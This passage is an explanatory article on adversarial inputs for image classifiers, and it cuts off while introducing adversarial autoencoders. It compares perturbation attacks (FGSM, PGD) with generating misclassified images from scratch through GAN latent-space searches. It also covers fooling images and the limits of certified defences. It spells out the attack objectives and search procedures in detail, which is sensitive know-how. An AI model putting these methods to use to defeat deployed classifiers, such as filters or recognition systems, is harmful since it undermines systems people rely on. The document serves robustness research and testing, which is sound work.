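# Generating adversarial inputs from scratch with GANs and adversarial autoencoders, compared with perturbing real inputs

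## How does generating an adversarial input differ from perturbing a real one?

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has chosen so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong although a person would get it right. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, a photograph of a panda with a faint layer of noise added. A person still sees a panda, but the image classifier GoogLeNet labels it a gibbon with high confidence. Most adversarial inputs are made this way, by slightly altering a real photograph, sentence or file. A smaller body of work creates the whole input with a generative model, a program that has learned from many examples what real data look like and can produce new examples.

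The model under attack is usually a classifier, a function f that takes an input x (for an image, its pixel values) and returns one label from a fixed list. In an evasion attack, the attacker doesn't interfere with the training of f and only chooses its inputs. Spammers did this long before deep learning by adding innocuous words to their messages until they got past the filter.

An attacker's method depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model, including its architecture and parameters, and can calculate how the output responds to each number in the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker can observe only the outputs, so they must either query the model many times or craft an input against another model and hope it works on this one too. Such inputs often do work on both models, a property called transferability. An attack can also be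 targeted, meaning f must return a particular wrong label, or untargeted, meaning any wrong label will do.

### Perturbing a real input

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It turns the ordinary training of a classifier around. Training uses a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that is large when a model with parameters θ gives the input x a low probability of its true label y, and it adjusts θ to make the loss smaller. FGSM holds θ fixed and adjusts x to make the loss larger:

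x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each number in the input, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. FGSM uses only the signs of these rates and moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

For example, a classifier with three inputs might compute the score s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 0.6 and answer "positive" whenever the score is above zero. The input x = (0.5, 0.6, 0.2), whose true label is positive, scores 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the classifier is correct. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the gradient with respect to the input is a negative multiple of the weights, here about −0.40 × (2, −1, 3) = (−0.80, 0.40, −1.20). Its signs are (−, +, −), so FGSM with ε = 0.1 changes x to x′ = (0.4, 0.7, 0.1). This new input scores 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the answer flips to "negative".

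None of those three changes would have been enough alone. The most damaging, to x₃, lowers the score by 0.3 and leaves it at 0.1. Together they lower it by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.6. In general, the shift equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For n inputs with an average absolute weight of m, that is εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε is fixed. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so with an average absolute weight of only 0.05, ε = 0.1 would shift the score by almost 4.

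For a linear classifier such as this one, FGSM finds the worst input that the limit ε allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. On a deep network FGSM is only an approximation, because it treats the loss as linear around x, but one network still misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that count against this explanation. The path from a real image to its FGSM version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, typically more than a path in a random direction does.

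If the slope changes along the way, it makes sense to take smaller steps and recompute it. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work on robustness:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Each round of PGD is an FGSM step of a smaller size α. The projection Π then moves any number more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. On the three-input classifier, PGD produces the same x′ as FGSM, because with α = 0.04, three steps move each input by 0.12 and the projection brings it back to 0.1. On a deep network, PGD improves considerably on FGSM, particularly when the attacker repeats the procedure from several random starting points within ε of x.

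Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this evidence they conjectured that no attack using only gradients will find inputs with a much higher loss than PGD does, though they allowed that isolated worse points might exist. They also used PGD for defence through adversarial training, which at each step replaces the training inputs with their perturbed versions and adjusts θ to reduce the loss on those. Under attack, their best networks kept over 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack of its kind and the standard benchmark for defences.

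Both formulas require a real input x and its true label y. The input x determines the region the attack may search, and y determines which answers count as wrong. An attacker who generates an input from scratch starts without either.

### Two definitions, and where the true label comes from

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) expresses the difference in two definitions. In the paper's notation, o(x) is the label that people would give an image x. It is defined only for images in O, the set of images that look realistic to people. T is a set of test images within O.

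- A *perturbation-based* adversarial example is an image x in O for which some test image x′ in T satisfies ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x).
- An *unrestricted* adversarial example is any image x in O for which o(x) ≠ f(x).

A perturbation-based example lies within ε of a test image that f classifies correctly, has the same true label as that image, and gets a different label from f. The distance ‖·‖ is most often the largest change to any single pixel, as in FGSM. An unrestricted example doesn't have to be close to a test image. It only has to get a different label from f than people would give it. Song and colleagues use a stop sign to illustrate the difference. A perturbation attack puts stickers or graffiti on an existing sign. The wider definition also covers a new sign manufactured to be misread, with a different font or a smaller size, as long as drivers still recognise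 it as a stop sign.

Every perturbation-based example satisfies the definition of an unrestricted one. The definitions depend on what an input is, not how it was made, so a clumsy 7 that a child wrote with no ill intent also qualifies if f classifies it as a 1. "From scratch" describes a procedure, and a generator could in principle produce an image that happens to lie within ε of a test image.

Without ε, experimenters lose their usual way of getting the true label. Strictly, a perturbation-based example must be one that people would label the same as the original image, but experimenters rarely ask them. They assume that the dataset's label for the original, x′, still holds after a small change. Goodfellow and colleagues made this explicit when they described adversarial training as learning from a labeller that "copies labels from nearby points". Copying the label lets a computer attack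 thousands of test images and count the errors with no person involved.

The assumption that a perturbed input keeps its original class depends on the choice of ε. On GoogLeNet, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. No one would expect so small a change to turn a picture of a panda into a picture of something else. On MNIST they used 0.25, which is plainly visible. They argued that people can still read the altered digits easily because each pixel amounts to either "ink" or "no ink".

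A generated image has no nearby real image from which to copy a label. The attacker requests a class from a generator, the intended label, and gets an image that may or may not belong to that class. Suppose the attacker requests a 4, but the generator produces an image that people read as a 9, and f also classifies it as a 9. An automatic count would record a successful attack because f disagrees with the intended label, even though the mistake was the generator's. Such cases would occur more often than the generator's usual error rate, because an attacker who searches for images on which f and the intended label disagree selects for the generator's errors as well as f's.

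Song and colleagues argue, under assumptions that they call strong, that in such a disagreement the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the generator. They paid crowd workers to label the generated images instead of relying on this argument, and counted an attack as successful only when the majority vote matched the intended label.

### Generators, autoencoders and latent codes

To make a realistic image without starting from one, an attacker needs a function that turns random numbers into realistic images. The generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced, obtains one by training two neural networks against each other. The generator g takes a latent code z, a short list of random numbers, and returns an image g(z). The discriminator D takes an image and returns the probability that it came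 from the training data and not from the generator. Training alternates between them. One update improves the discriminator at telling real images from generated ones, and the next changes the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In symbols, the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

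min over g, max over D, of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(g(z)))]

where the first average runs over real images x and the second over random codes z. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the best generator reproduces the distribution of the training data exactly, and the discriminator is then reduced to answering ½ for every image. Real networks fall short of that. One known failure is that the generator maps many different codes to the same image and loses the variety of the data.

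The code z is useful to an attacker because it is much shorter than the image, and similar codes tend to give similar images. A small change to z might thicken a stroke or tilt a digit, whereas a small change to the pixels would add noise. Many generators also take a label as a second input, g(z, y), which lets the attacker specify the intended label. However, a plain GAN gives no explicit probability for an image, so it cannot be used to check how typical an output is. It also provides no way to recover the code that would produce a given image.

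An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an input into a latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. An autoencoder on its own is a poor source of new images, because nothing in that training controls where the codes lie, and a code picked at random may decode to nonsense. To address this, Makhzani and colleagues added a discriminator that compares codes instead of images in *Adversarial Autoencoders* (2015). It receives codes from the encoder and random draws from a distribution chosen by the designer, and the encoder changes until the two are hard to tell apart. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), a tutorial, points out that the encoder plays the role of a GAN's generator, and gives the normal distribution as a typical choice. After training, the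 designer can draw a code from that distribution and decode it into something new.

The word "adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" and "adversarial autoencoder" refers to the contest between two networks during training. Neither model attacks a classifier unless someone adapts it to do so. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues use the term, is a defence against adversarial inputs.

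### What each method starts from

An attacker can use the generative model at different points, and the clearest way to sort the resulting attacks is by what they start from.

FGSM and PGD start from a real input and alter it directly. So does AdvGAN, a 2018 attack that uses a GAN, which shows that an attack can use a generative model without generating inputs from scratch. As Song and colleagues note, AdvGAN's adversarial images are still small, bounded perturbations of real ones, so the attacker can assume that the true label has not changed.

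Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, also start from a real input, but they alter its latent code. They train a GAN and a separate network, the inverter, which maps images back to codes because the GAN does not. The attack finds the code of a real image and draws thousands of random codes in a narrow range around it. The generator turns each code into an image, and the attacker queries f on the result. If no image changes the prediction, the attack widens the range slightly and samples again. Otherwise, among the images that change the prediction, it keeps the one whose code is closest to the original. The attack is black-box because it needs only the outputs of f. The changes look like edits to a drawing, such as dimming the vertical stroke of a 5, which in one case made the classifier predict 3.

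A short distance between codes does not keep the true label the same in the way that a small ε does. Zhao and colleagues require the prediction to change, f(x*) ≠ f(x), but set no condition on how people would label x*. In their experiment with photographs of churches and towers, the images generated to change the prediction from "church" to "tower" have sharper roofs or narrower buildings, and in some a tree has become a tower. A person might well call such a picture a tower, in which case the classifier would be right. The classifier was also weak, with an accuracy of 71.3% on two classes, so its prediction was easy to change.

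Song and colleagues' attack starts from an intended label and a random code instead of a real input. It then searches nearby codes for one that generates an image f misclassifies. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, eliminate this search by retraining the generator against f, so that ideally it turns any random code and intended label directly into an adversarial image.

Of these attacks, only those of Song and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues generate inputs from scratch. In the attack of Zhao and colleagues, the generator produces every pixel of the final image, but the attack starts from the code of a particular real image and stays as close to that code as it can. Generating from scratch can still depend on real data. Song and colleagues trained their generator on every part of each dataset, including the test images, assuming that an attacker can obtain many images.

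Some attacks at the far end of this ordering still make small perturbations, but to generated images rather than real ones. One variant of the attack by Song and colleagues adds slight pixel noise to the generated image. Wang and colleagues train their adversarial generator to keep its output close, pixel by pixel, to what the original generator would produce from the same code.

### Does each class of examples contain the previous one?

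Wang and colleagues use the word "unrestricted" more narrowly than Song and colleagues do, which can mislead readers of both papers. *AT-GAN* defines an unrestricted example as an output g(z*) of a given generator, where z* is within a small distance of another code z, people give g(z) and g(z*) the same label, and f classifies g(z) correctly but g(z*) incorrectly. Song and colleagues search for examples this way, but their definition is broader. Wang and colleagues use a third term, *non-constrained* adversarial examples, for all images g*(z) from their own retrained generator g* that f and people label differently. They say it is clear from the definitions that perturbation-based examples are a subset of unrestricted ones, which are in turn a subset of non-constrained ones.

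The first half of the claim is trivially true under Song and colleagues' definition of "unrestricted". It is false under the narrower definition, because the generator may be unable to produce a perturbed test image. For example, the three-input classifier from above could be paired with a generator that has a one-number code, g(z) = (z, z + 0.1, z − 0.3). We assume that people would label everything this generator produces, and the FGSM input too, as positive. At z = 0.5 the generator reproduces the real input (0.5, 0.6, 0.2), which FGSM turned into (0.4, 0.7, 0.1), a point the classifier misclassifies. The generator can't produce that point, because a first coordinate of 0.4 requires z = 0.4, and the second coordinate is then 0.5, not 0.7.

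The generator also has adversarial outputs. The classifier's score on g(z) is 4z − 1.6, so it errs whenever z is below 0.4, for instance on g(0.35) = (0.35, 0.45, 0.05). That point differs from the real input by 0.15 in every coordinate, which exceeds the limit of ε = 0.1. If (0.5, 0.6, 0.2) is the only test input, the generator's adversarial outputs do not overlap with the adversarial inputs found by perturbation.

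The same is true of real generators, such as the one Zhao and colleagues trained on MNIST, which turns a code of 64 numbers into an image of 784 pixels. Its possible outputs form a surface of at most 64 dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, so shifting every pixel of an output up or down by ε will almost always move it off that surface. Many unaltered test images probably do not lie exactly on the surface either, which is why Zhao and colleagues' inverter has to minimise a reconstruction error.

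The second half of the claim fails for a similar reason. Non-constrained examples come from the retrained generator g*, while unrestricted examples come from the original generator g, and the definitions don't guarantee that g* can produce every image g can.

Song and colleagues show that perturbation can be treated as a special case of generation. If the "generator" is a lookup table that returns the z-th test image, and the attack may add small pixel noise to that image, the result is essentially FGSM or PGD. This equivalence depends on the special generator and does not extend to a trained GAN. A classifier that withstood every output of some GAN could therefore still fail on a test image with a little noise added, and one that withstood such noise could still fail on a GAN's output.

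### Fooling images

Some inputs are generated from scratch but fit none of these definitions. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started with random noise and used an evolutionary algorithm that mutated the images at random and kept, for each class, the one the classifier labelled with the highest confidence. On MNIST, fewer than 50 generations were enough to produce images for every digit that look like static to people but that the classifier labelled with at least 99.99% confidence. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, were harder to fool with this kind of noise. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, though 45 classes had an image above 99%. When Nguyen and colleagues switched to an encoding that favours regular patterns, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

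These are fooling images. People would not assign them to any class, so o(x) has no value, the images lie outside the set O, and there is no correct label for f to get wrong. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because some of the patterned images share features with the predicted class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. People who already know the predicted class can often see what led to the prediction, but without being told, they do not recognise the object.

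Fooling images also take almost no computation to make. In an appendix to the FGSM paper, Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network trained on MNIST, without any evolution or search. The network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them, at an average confidence of 92.8%. An attacker who only wants a confident wrong answer therefore doesn't need a generative model. The GAN or autoencoder is used to produce an image that people will still recognise as a 4.

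## How does a search through a GAN's latent space find an adversarial image?

In the latent search of Song and colleagues, the attacker first trains a generator on ordinary images, without using the target classifier f. The attacker then fixes the generator, chooses a class, and searches for a latent code whose image f misclassifies. The attacker can therefore use the same generator against any number of classifiers.

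The generator has to produce images of the requested class reliably, because that class is the attacker's only evidence of an image's true label. Song and colleagues chose an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), a design from *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2016). Its generator receives a label as well as a random code. Its discriminator estimates whether an image is real and includes an auxiliary classifier, written c, that returns a probability for each class. Training pushes the generator towards images that look real and that c assigns to the requested class.

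In these experiments, the attacker has more data than the defender. Song and colleagues trained the generator on all of each dataset, including the test images, but trained their own classifiers only on the training images. For SVHN, a set of house-number digits from Google Street View, the generator had about 630,000 images and the classifier had 73,257. The experiments don't vary the amount of data, so they don't show how well an attacker with less data would do.

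### The loss that guides the search

The attacker picks a source class yₛ, which people should see in the image, and a target class yₜ, which f should report. The search draws a code z⁰ of m random numbers from a normal distribution, sets z = z⁰, and then changes z by gradient descent to reduce

L(z) = −log f(yₜ | g(z, yₛ)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(yₛ | g(z, yₛ))

Here f(y | x) is the probability that f assigns to label y for image x, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the attacker sets. The attack is white-box because the attacker has to backpropagate the gradient through f and then the generator to the latent code.

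The first term falls as f becomes more confident in the target class. Without it, nothing would push f towards a mistake.

The second term is zero while every number in the code stays within ε of its starting value, and rises steadily as any number moves further away. Here ε applies to the code, not the pixels. Song and colleagues included this term to get varied images, because without it the search might produce the same adversarial 4 from every starting point.

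The third term is low when the auxiliary classifier still recognises the source class. If the attacker drops this term, the search can lower the first term simply by moving to a latent code for which the generator produces a real 9.

Suppose an attacker wants an image of a 4 that f classifies as a 9, using a code of four numbers with ε = 0.1, λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 1. The search starts at (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.8) and after some steps reaches (0.55, −1.0, 0.3, 0.5). The four numbers have changed by 0.05, 0.2, 0 and 0.3. The excesses over ε are 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.2, which average 0.075. If f gives the 9 a probability of 0.6 and c gives the 4 a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.51 + 0.75 + 0.11 = 1.37. The table compares this code with the starting code and with a more distant one.

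| Code | f's probability for 9 | Average excess | c's probability for 4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 4.62 |
| After some steps | 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.90 | 1.37 |
| Further away, where the generator draws a real 9 | 0.95 | 0.200 | 0.05 | 5.05 |

The first term alone would rank the distant code ahead, with 0.05 against 0.51, but adding either of the other two terms reverses the order.

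Song and colleagues report setting λ₂ = 0 for every MNIST run, so the auxiliary classifier played no part in those searches, and only closeness to the starting code helped to preserve the label. On SVHN and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they set both weights to 100. The third term is useful only if c and f make different mistakes, and Song and colleagues hypothesize that they do. If c were wrong wherever f is, the first and third terms would oppose each other.

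If f still doesn't assign the image to the target class after a fixed number of steps (500 for the targeted MNIST attacks), the search discards the latent code and draws a new one. It repeats this until it succeeds, so f assigns every returned image to the target class. Song and colleagues define the success rate as the share of returned images that people assign to the source class (label validity), so it doesn't count failed starts.

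### Adding pixel noise, and how perturbation becomes a special case

A generator can produce only a small part of all possible images. To widen the choice, Song and colleagues let the search adjust the pixels as well:

g(z, τ, y) = g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ)

The variable τ holds one number per pixel, and the search adjusts it together with z. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no pixel can change by more than ε_attack. Song and colleagues argue that the true label stays the same as long as ε_attack is small. They used 0.03 on SVHN and CelebA, but 0.3 on MNIST, which is more than the plainly visible 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used with FGSM. The MNIST labels therefore depend on people's judgments of the images.

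The same formula also explains why a lookup table of test images turns the search into an ordinary perturbation attack. The code z is then a whole number, and drawing z⁰ at random means picking a real test image x of the source class. Any other whole number differs from z⁰ by at least 1, so choosing it would cost at least λ₁(1 − ε). As λ₁ grows without limit, z has to stay at z⁰. With λ₂ = 0 the third term disappears, and what is left is

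minimise over τ: −log f(yₜ | x + ε_attack · tanh(τ))

This is the objective of a targeted perturbation attack in which each pixel of x may change by up to ε_attack. A targeted FGSM would take one signed step towards the solution, and PGD would take several. Song and colleagues' search uses tanh instead of PGD's projection and rescales the gradient instead of taking its sign, so they say they recover an objective "similar to" those of FGSM and PGD.

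### Attacking classifiers that carry a certificate

Song and colleagues first attacked two MNIST networks that came with certificates. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within ε changes a given network's answer on a given input.

For a linear classifier, the proof takes one line. In the FGSM example, changing each of the three input values by up to 0.1 could lower the classifier's score by at most 0.6, so any input that scores above 0.6 has a certificate for ε = 0.1. The input (0.7, 0.5, 0.2) has one because it scores 1.4 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.9.

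A neural network's slopes change from place to place. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, handle this for networks with one hidden layer by computing an upper limit on the sum of absolute slopes anywhere within ε of the input. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, handle deeper networks by enclosing every output that a perturbation could produce in a larger region with a simpler shape, then checking whether every point in that region gives the same answer. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that no attack can push the error on test images above 35%, while Wong and Kolter prove a limit of 5.8%.

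Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images per digit against each network, using an untargeted search and no pixel noise. Five crowd workers labelled each image and could answer "N/A" if it did not look like any digit. Workers also labelled real MNIST images as a check on the procedure, and their majority vote matched the dataset label for 99.6% of them. The majority vote matched the intended label for 86.6% of the images generated against Raghunathan and colleagues' network and 88.8% of those generated against Wong and Kolter's.

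The digit 1 did far worse than the others, at 48.3% and 57.3% for the two networks. The next lowest was the 7, at about 81% for both. The 1 probably did worse because it is a single stroke, so almost anything the search adds to it makes a different digit or no digit at all.

The paper lists these success rates beside the certified limits of 35.0% and 5.8%, but the two columns measure different things. Wong and Kolter's 5.8% is a limit on the share of test images that an attacker could exploit. The 88.8% is a share of only those images that already fool the network, so it would stay the same even if just one starting code in a thousand led to such an image.

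The certificates also remain true. In the earlier example with the three-input classifier, the generator produced the point (0.35, 0.45, 0.05), which should be positive but scores −0.2. This doesn't contradict the certificate for (0.7, 0.5, 0.2), because the first coordinates differ by 0.35 and the certificate covers only points within 0.1. Nothing guarantees that a new image is classified correctly if it isn't close to a certified input. Even for a certified input, the certificate proves only that small changes won't change the answer, and Wong and Kolter note that "the network could still be predicting the wrong class."

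Nor does it take a generative model to get outside a certificate. Song and colleagues raised the limit for PGD until its success rates roughly matched their own. With ε = 0.31 PGD reached 86.0% against the first network, and with ε = 0.2 it reached 83.5% against the second. (The larger perturbations were easier for people to spot than the generated images.)

Song and colleagues write that their result does not mean the defence is broken, because they consider a different threat. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, still found the comparison "somewhat misleading" and asked them to state more explicitly that it was not a fair test of the defences. The experiment does show that both certified networks misclassified thousands of digits that most people read correctly, in a part of the input space that the certificates did not cover.

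### Attacking adversarially trained classifiers

The second set of experiments targeted networks defended by adversarial training, which gives no proof of robustness but works on larger problems. The MNIST target was Mądry and colleagues' network. For SVHN and CelebA, Song and colleagues trained their own ResNets, a standard type of deep network. The CelebA network labelled faces as female or male. Song and colleagues generated 100 images for each pair of source and target classes, and workers labelled them as before. The table gives success rates in per cent, with PGD for reference.

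| Dataset | PGD | Latent search | Latent search with pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| SVHN | 59.9 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| CelebA | 20.5 | 91.1 | 86.7 |

Song and colleagues warn that the PGD column is not directly comparable, because those attacks were untargeted and limited to small perturbations. Its rates also have a different denominator, all the images that PGD tried to alter. The column mainly shows how well each network resists ordinary attacks, and the SVHN network did not resist them very well. The high figure for CelebA also calls for some caution, because a worker guessing between only two classes will often agree with the intended label.

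Pixel noise made little difference on MNIST, helped on SVHN and hurt on CelebA. It had a clearer effect on transferability. Song and colleagues took the MNIST images that fooled Mądry and colleagues' network, removed those that workers had judged invalid, and gave the rest to five other classifiers. The figures below are the percentages of these images that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Ordinary test images | Generated images | Generated images with noise |
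|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' design, ordinary training | 99.5 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3 | 92.7 | 73.8 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4 | 93.7 | 84.9 |
| Certified network with one hidden layer | 95.8 | 77.1 | 78.1 |
| Certified deeper network | 98.2 | 84.3 | 63.0 |

Without noise, the images transferred best to the network of Raghunathan and colleagues, which misclassified 22.9% of them, compared with 4.2% of ordinary images. With noise, they transferred best to Wong and Kolter's network, which misclassified 37.0%. Song and colleagues call this transfer moderate, which seems fair for the noisy images. Without noise, two undefended networks classified more than 92% of the images correctly, so the search had mostly found mistakes peculiar to the network it attacked. The search would be much less useful to an attacker without access to that network.

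The same figures support the workers' labels. An image that was really halfway between a 4 and a 9 should be hard for every classifier, but most of these images were misclassified by only one.

### Why would a small change of code be enough?

Song and colleagues explain their attack by extending the linear argument for FGSM from pixels to codes. If a two-class classifier's score s for a generated image is roughly linear in the image's code, s(g(z, y)) ≈ w·z + b, then an FGSM-like step of ε on each of the code's m numbers shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Song and colleagues write this shift as ε·m, which assumes an average absolute weight of 1. With 100 numbers, an average absolute weight of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the shift would be 5, which is often large enough to change the predicted class.

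The argument assumes that the generator always produces an image of the requested class, that the score stays close to linear over the whole step, and that the weights do not shrink as codes get longer. It also assumes that f is right about g(z⁰, y) for all z⁰. Taken literally, this last assumption means no adversarial image could exist, because the code the search finds is also a possible starting code, so f would be right about its image too. It is enough to assume that f is right about images from typical codes. The linearity assumption is also doubtful, because there is evidence that a deep network's slope changes many times between a real image and its FGSM version, and the generator's layers add further changes.

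Even if all of this held, it would explain only why f changes its answer. It wouldn't explain why people keep theirs. For that, Song and colleagues offer a second argument in an appendix. They consider a random matrix with m inputs and n outputs, whose entries are independent and no larger than K, and prove that when each input moves by at most ε, the average change per output is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

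4εK · √(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ))/n) + εKm

The limit is lower for a function with few inputs and many outputs, such as a generator, than for one with many inputs and few outputs, such as a classifier. For δ = 0.01, the limit is about 72εK for a generator that maps 64 numbers to 784 pixels, and about 1,600εK for a classifier that maps 784 pixels to 10 scores. They conclude that when f and the intended label disagree, the classifier is more likely to be wrong because it is the more sensitive function.

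They admit that they have not proved the step from random matrices to real networks. Both figures are also upper limits, so comparing them does not establish which function changes more, and K may differ between the two networks. An average over pixels is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since darkening a few pixels can close the top of a 4 and make it a 9. The crowd workers' votes support the conclusion for most digits but contradict it for the 1 on the network of Raghunathan and colleagues, where the generator failed to produce a recognisable 1 more than half the time.

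How common such errors are depends on the data. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used clean, controlled images with a known generative process and reported that adversarial examples in latent space were "incredibly rare", although pixel changes easily fooled the same kind of model. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) searched from the codes of real images and found some on a dataset of letters in different fonts, whose true latent space was also known, so they can exist even with a perfect generator. But the 2022 study found fewer than the linear argument predicts, since that argument would make them plentiful wherever codes are long.

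### Searches with stronger generators

Reviewers were also concerned about scale, because all of the experiments used small, simple images. The AC-GAN was hard to extend, and its designers had trained 100 separate models with ten classes each to cover ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

StyleGAN, which appeared at the end of 2018, produced 1024 × 1024-pixel faces and gave attackers a better space to search. It turns the random code into an intermediate code, which sets the "style" of the image at each layer of the generator. Early layers control coarse features such as camera viewpoint, and later ones control colours and materials. Separate random noise at each layer fills in fine detail.

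In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) search these style and noise variables instead of the original code. They generate an image from a random seed, then adjust the style or noise variables with signed gradient steps, as in FGSM, usually towards the class to which f assigns the lowest probability. On LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects, fewer than ten steps were enough on average.

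Three workers labelled each of 4,800 images from LSUN, and the majority label matched the true class for 98.7% of the images with altered styles and 99.7% of those with altered noise. These rates are much higher than the AC-GAN's, but part of the gap may exist because the LSUN classifiers had no defence, so smaller changes could fool them. The labelling study left out the faces, where the attack changed "male" to "female" and vice versa. Human labels would have been especially useful there, because some of the changes removed men's beards or made women's faces more masculine.

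Poursaeed and colleagues also tested a certified ImageNet classifier, whose accuracy fell from 63.1% on clean images to 37.8% with altered noise and 21.7% with altered styles. As on MNIST, the certificate covers a neighbourhood of a given input, and these images lie outside it, so their claim to have broken the certified defence is too strong.

They criticise the earlier search because small changes to the AC-GAN's code can produce large changes in the image, and because requiring two classifiers to disagree lowers image quality. The second objection can't apply to the MNIST runs, where the weight of the auxiliary classifier was zero. Their more concrete evidence comes from adversarial training. Training classifiers on images from the AC-GAN search lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on the three datasets. Training on their own images raised it slightly, from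 88.9% to 89.5% on LSUN.

Software testers have since used the method to find the inputs on which a classifier is least certain. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) uses StyleGAN's intermediate code to move an image towards the boundary between its class and another chosen class. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to compare two ways of keeping such codes within a safe range. Using a binary search to control how codes were mixed exposed more faults than pulling random codes towards typical values, and the images were more varied and more often valid.

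A better generator still has limits. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that a GAN's latent space is far smaller than the space of images, and that a generator trained on faces is useless for attacking a classifier of anything else. It is criticizing the attack in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022), which needs only f's top label but starts from the codes of real photographs. *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (2022) gets around the first limit by altering StyleGAN's weights along with the code.

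Other searches don't use gradients. In *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025) keep a population of 50 or 100 codes, recombine and mutate them over 400 generations, and favour those whose images confuse f. In their better version, f misclassified 35% of the images generated for MNIST and 75% of those for CIFAR-10. The search found 108,399 misclassified images for the digit 3 but only 1,698 for the digit 9.

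These rates are not comparable with the 84% to 92% of Song and colleagues, who made sure that every image fooled f and then measured how many of the images people labelled as intended. Nesmachnow and Toutouh measured how many images fooled f. They state that all of them could be classified correctly by eye, but they don't report a labelling study. That assumption is riskier than usual here because their search gives high scores to images for which f's two most probable classes are nearly tied, and an image that really is halfway between a 3 and a 9 would score very well.

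## How are adversarial autoencoders used to create adversarial inputs?

Zhao, Dua and Singh had to train an inverter because a GAN can't recover an image's code. An autoencoder's encoder does this, and the adversarial autoencoder of Makhzani and colleagues is also trained so that its decoder can turn random codes into plausible images.

### Why random codes decode to something recognisable

Suppose a plain autoencoder learns to encode pictures of 4s and 9s as single numbers and rebuild the pictures from those numbers. It might place all the 4s between 10 and 11 and all the 9s between 50 and 51. It rebuilds every picture almost exactly, so the reconstruction loss is low. But the decoder was never trained on a code of 30, or on the codes near zero that a standard normal distribution would supply, so its output for them could be anything.

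Makhzani and colleagues prevent this by alternating two phases on each small batch of data. The reconstruction phase is ordinary autoencoder training, and the regularisation phase is the contest over codes between the discriminator and the encoder. What has to match the prior p(z), the distribution that the designer chose, is the distribution of all the codes taken together:

q(z) = ∫ q(z | x) p_d(x) dx

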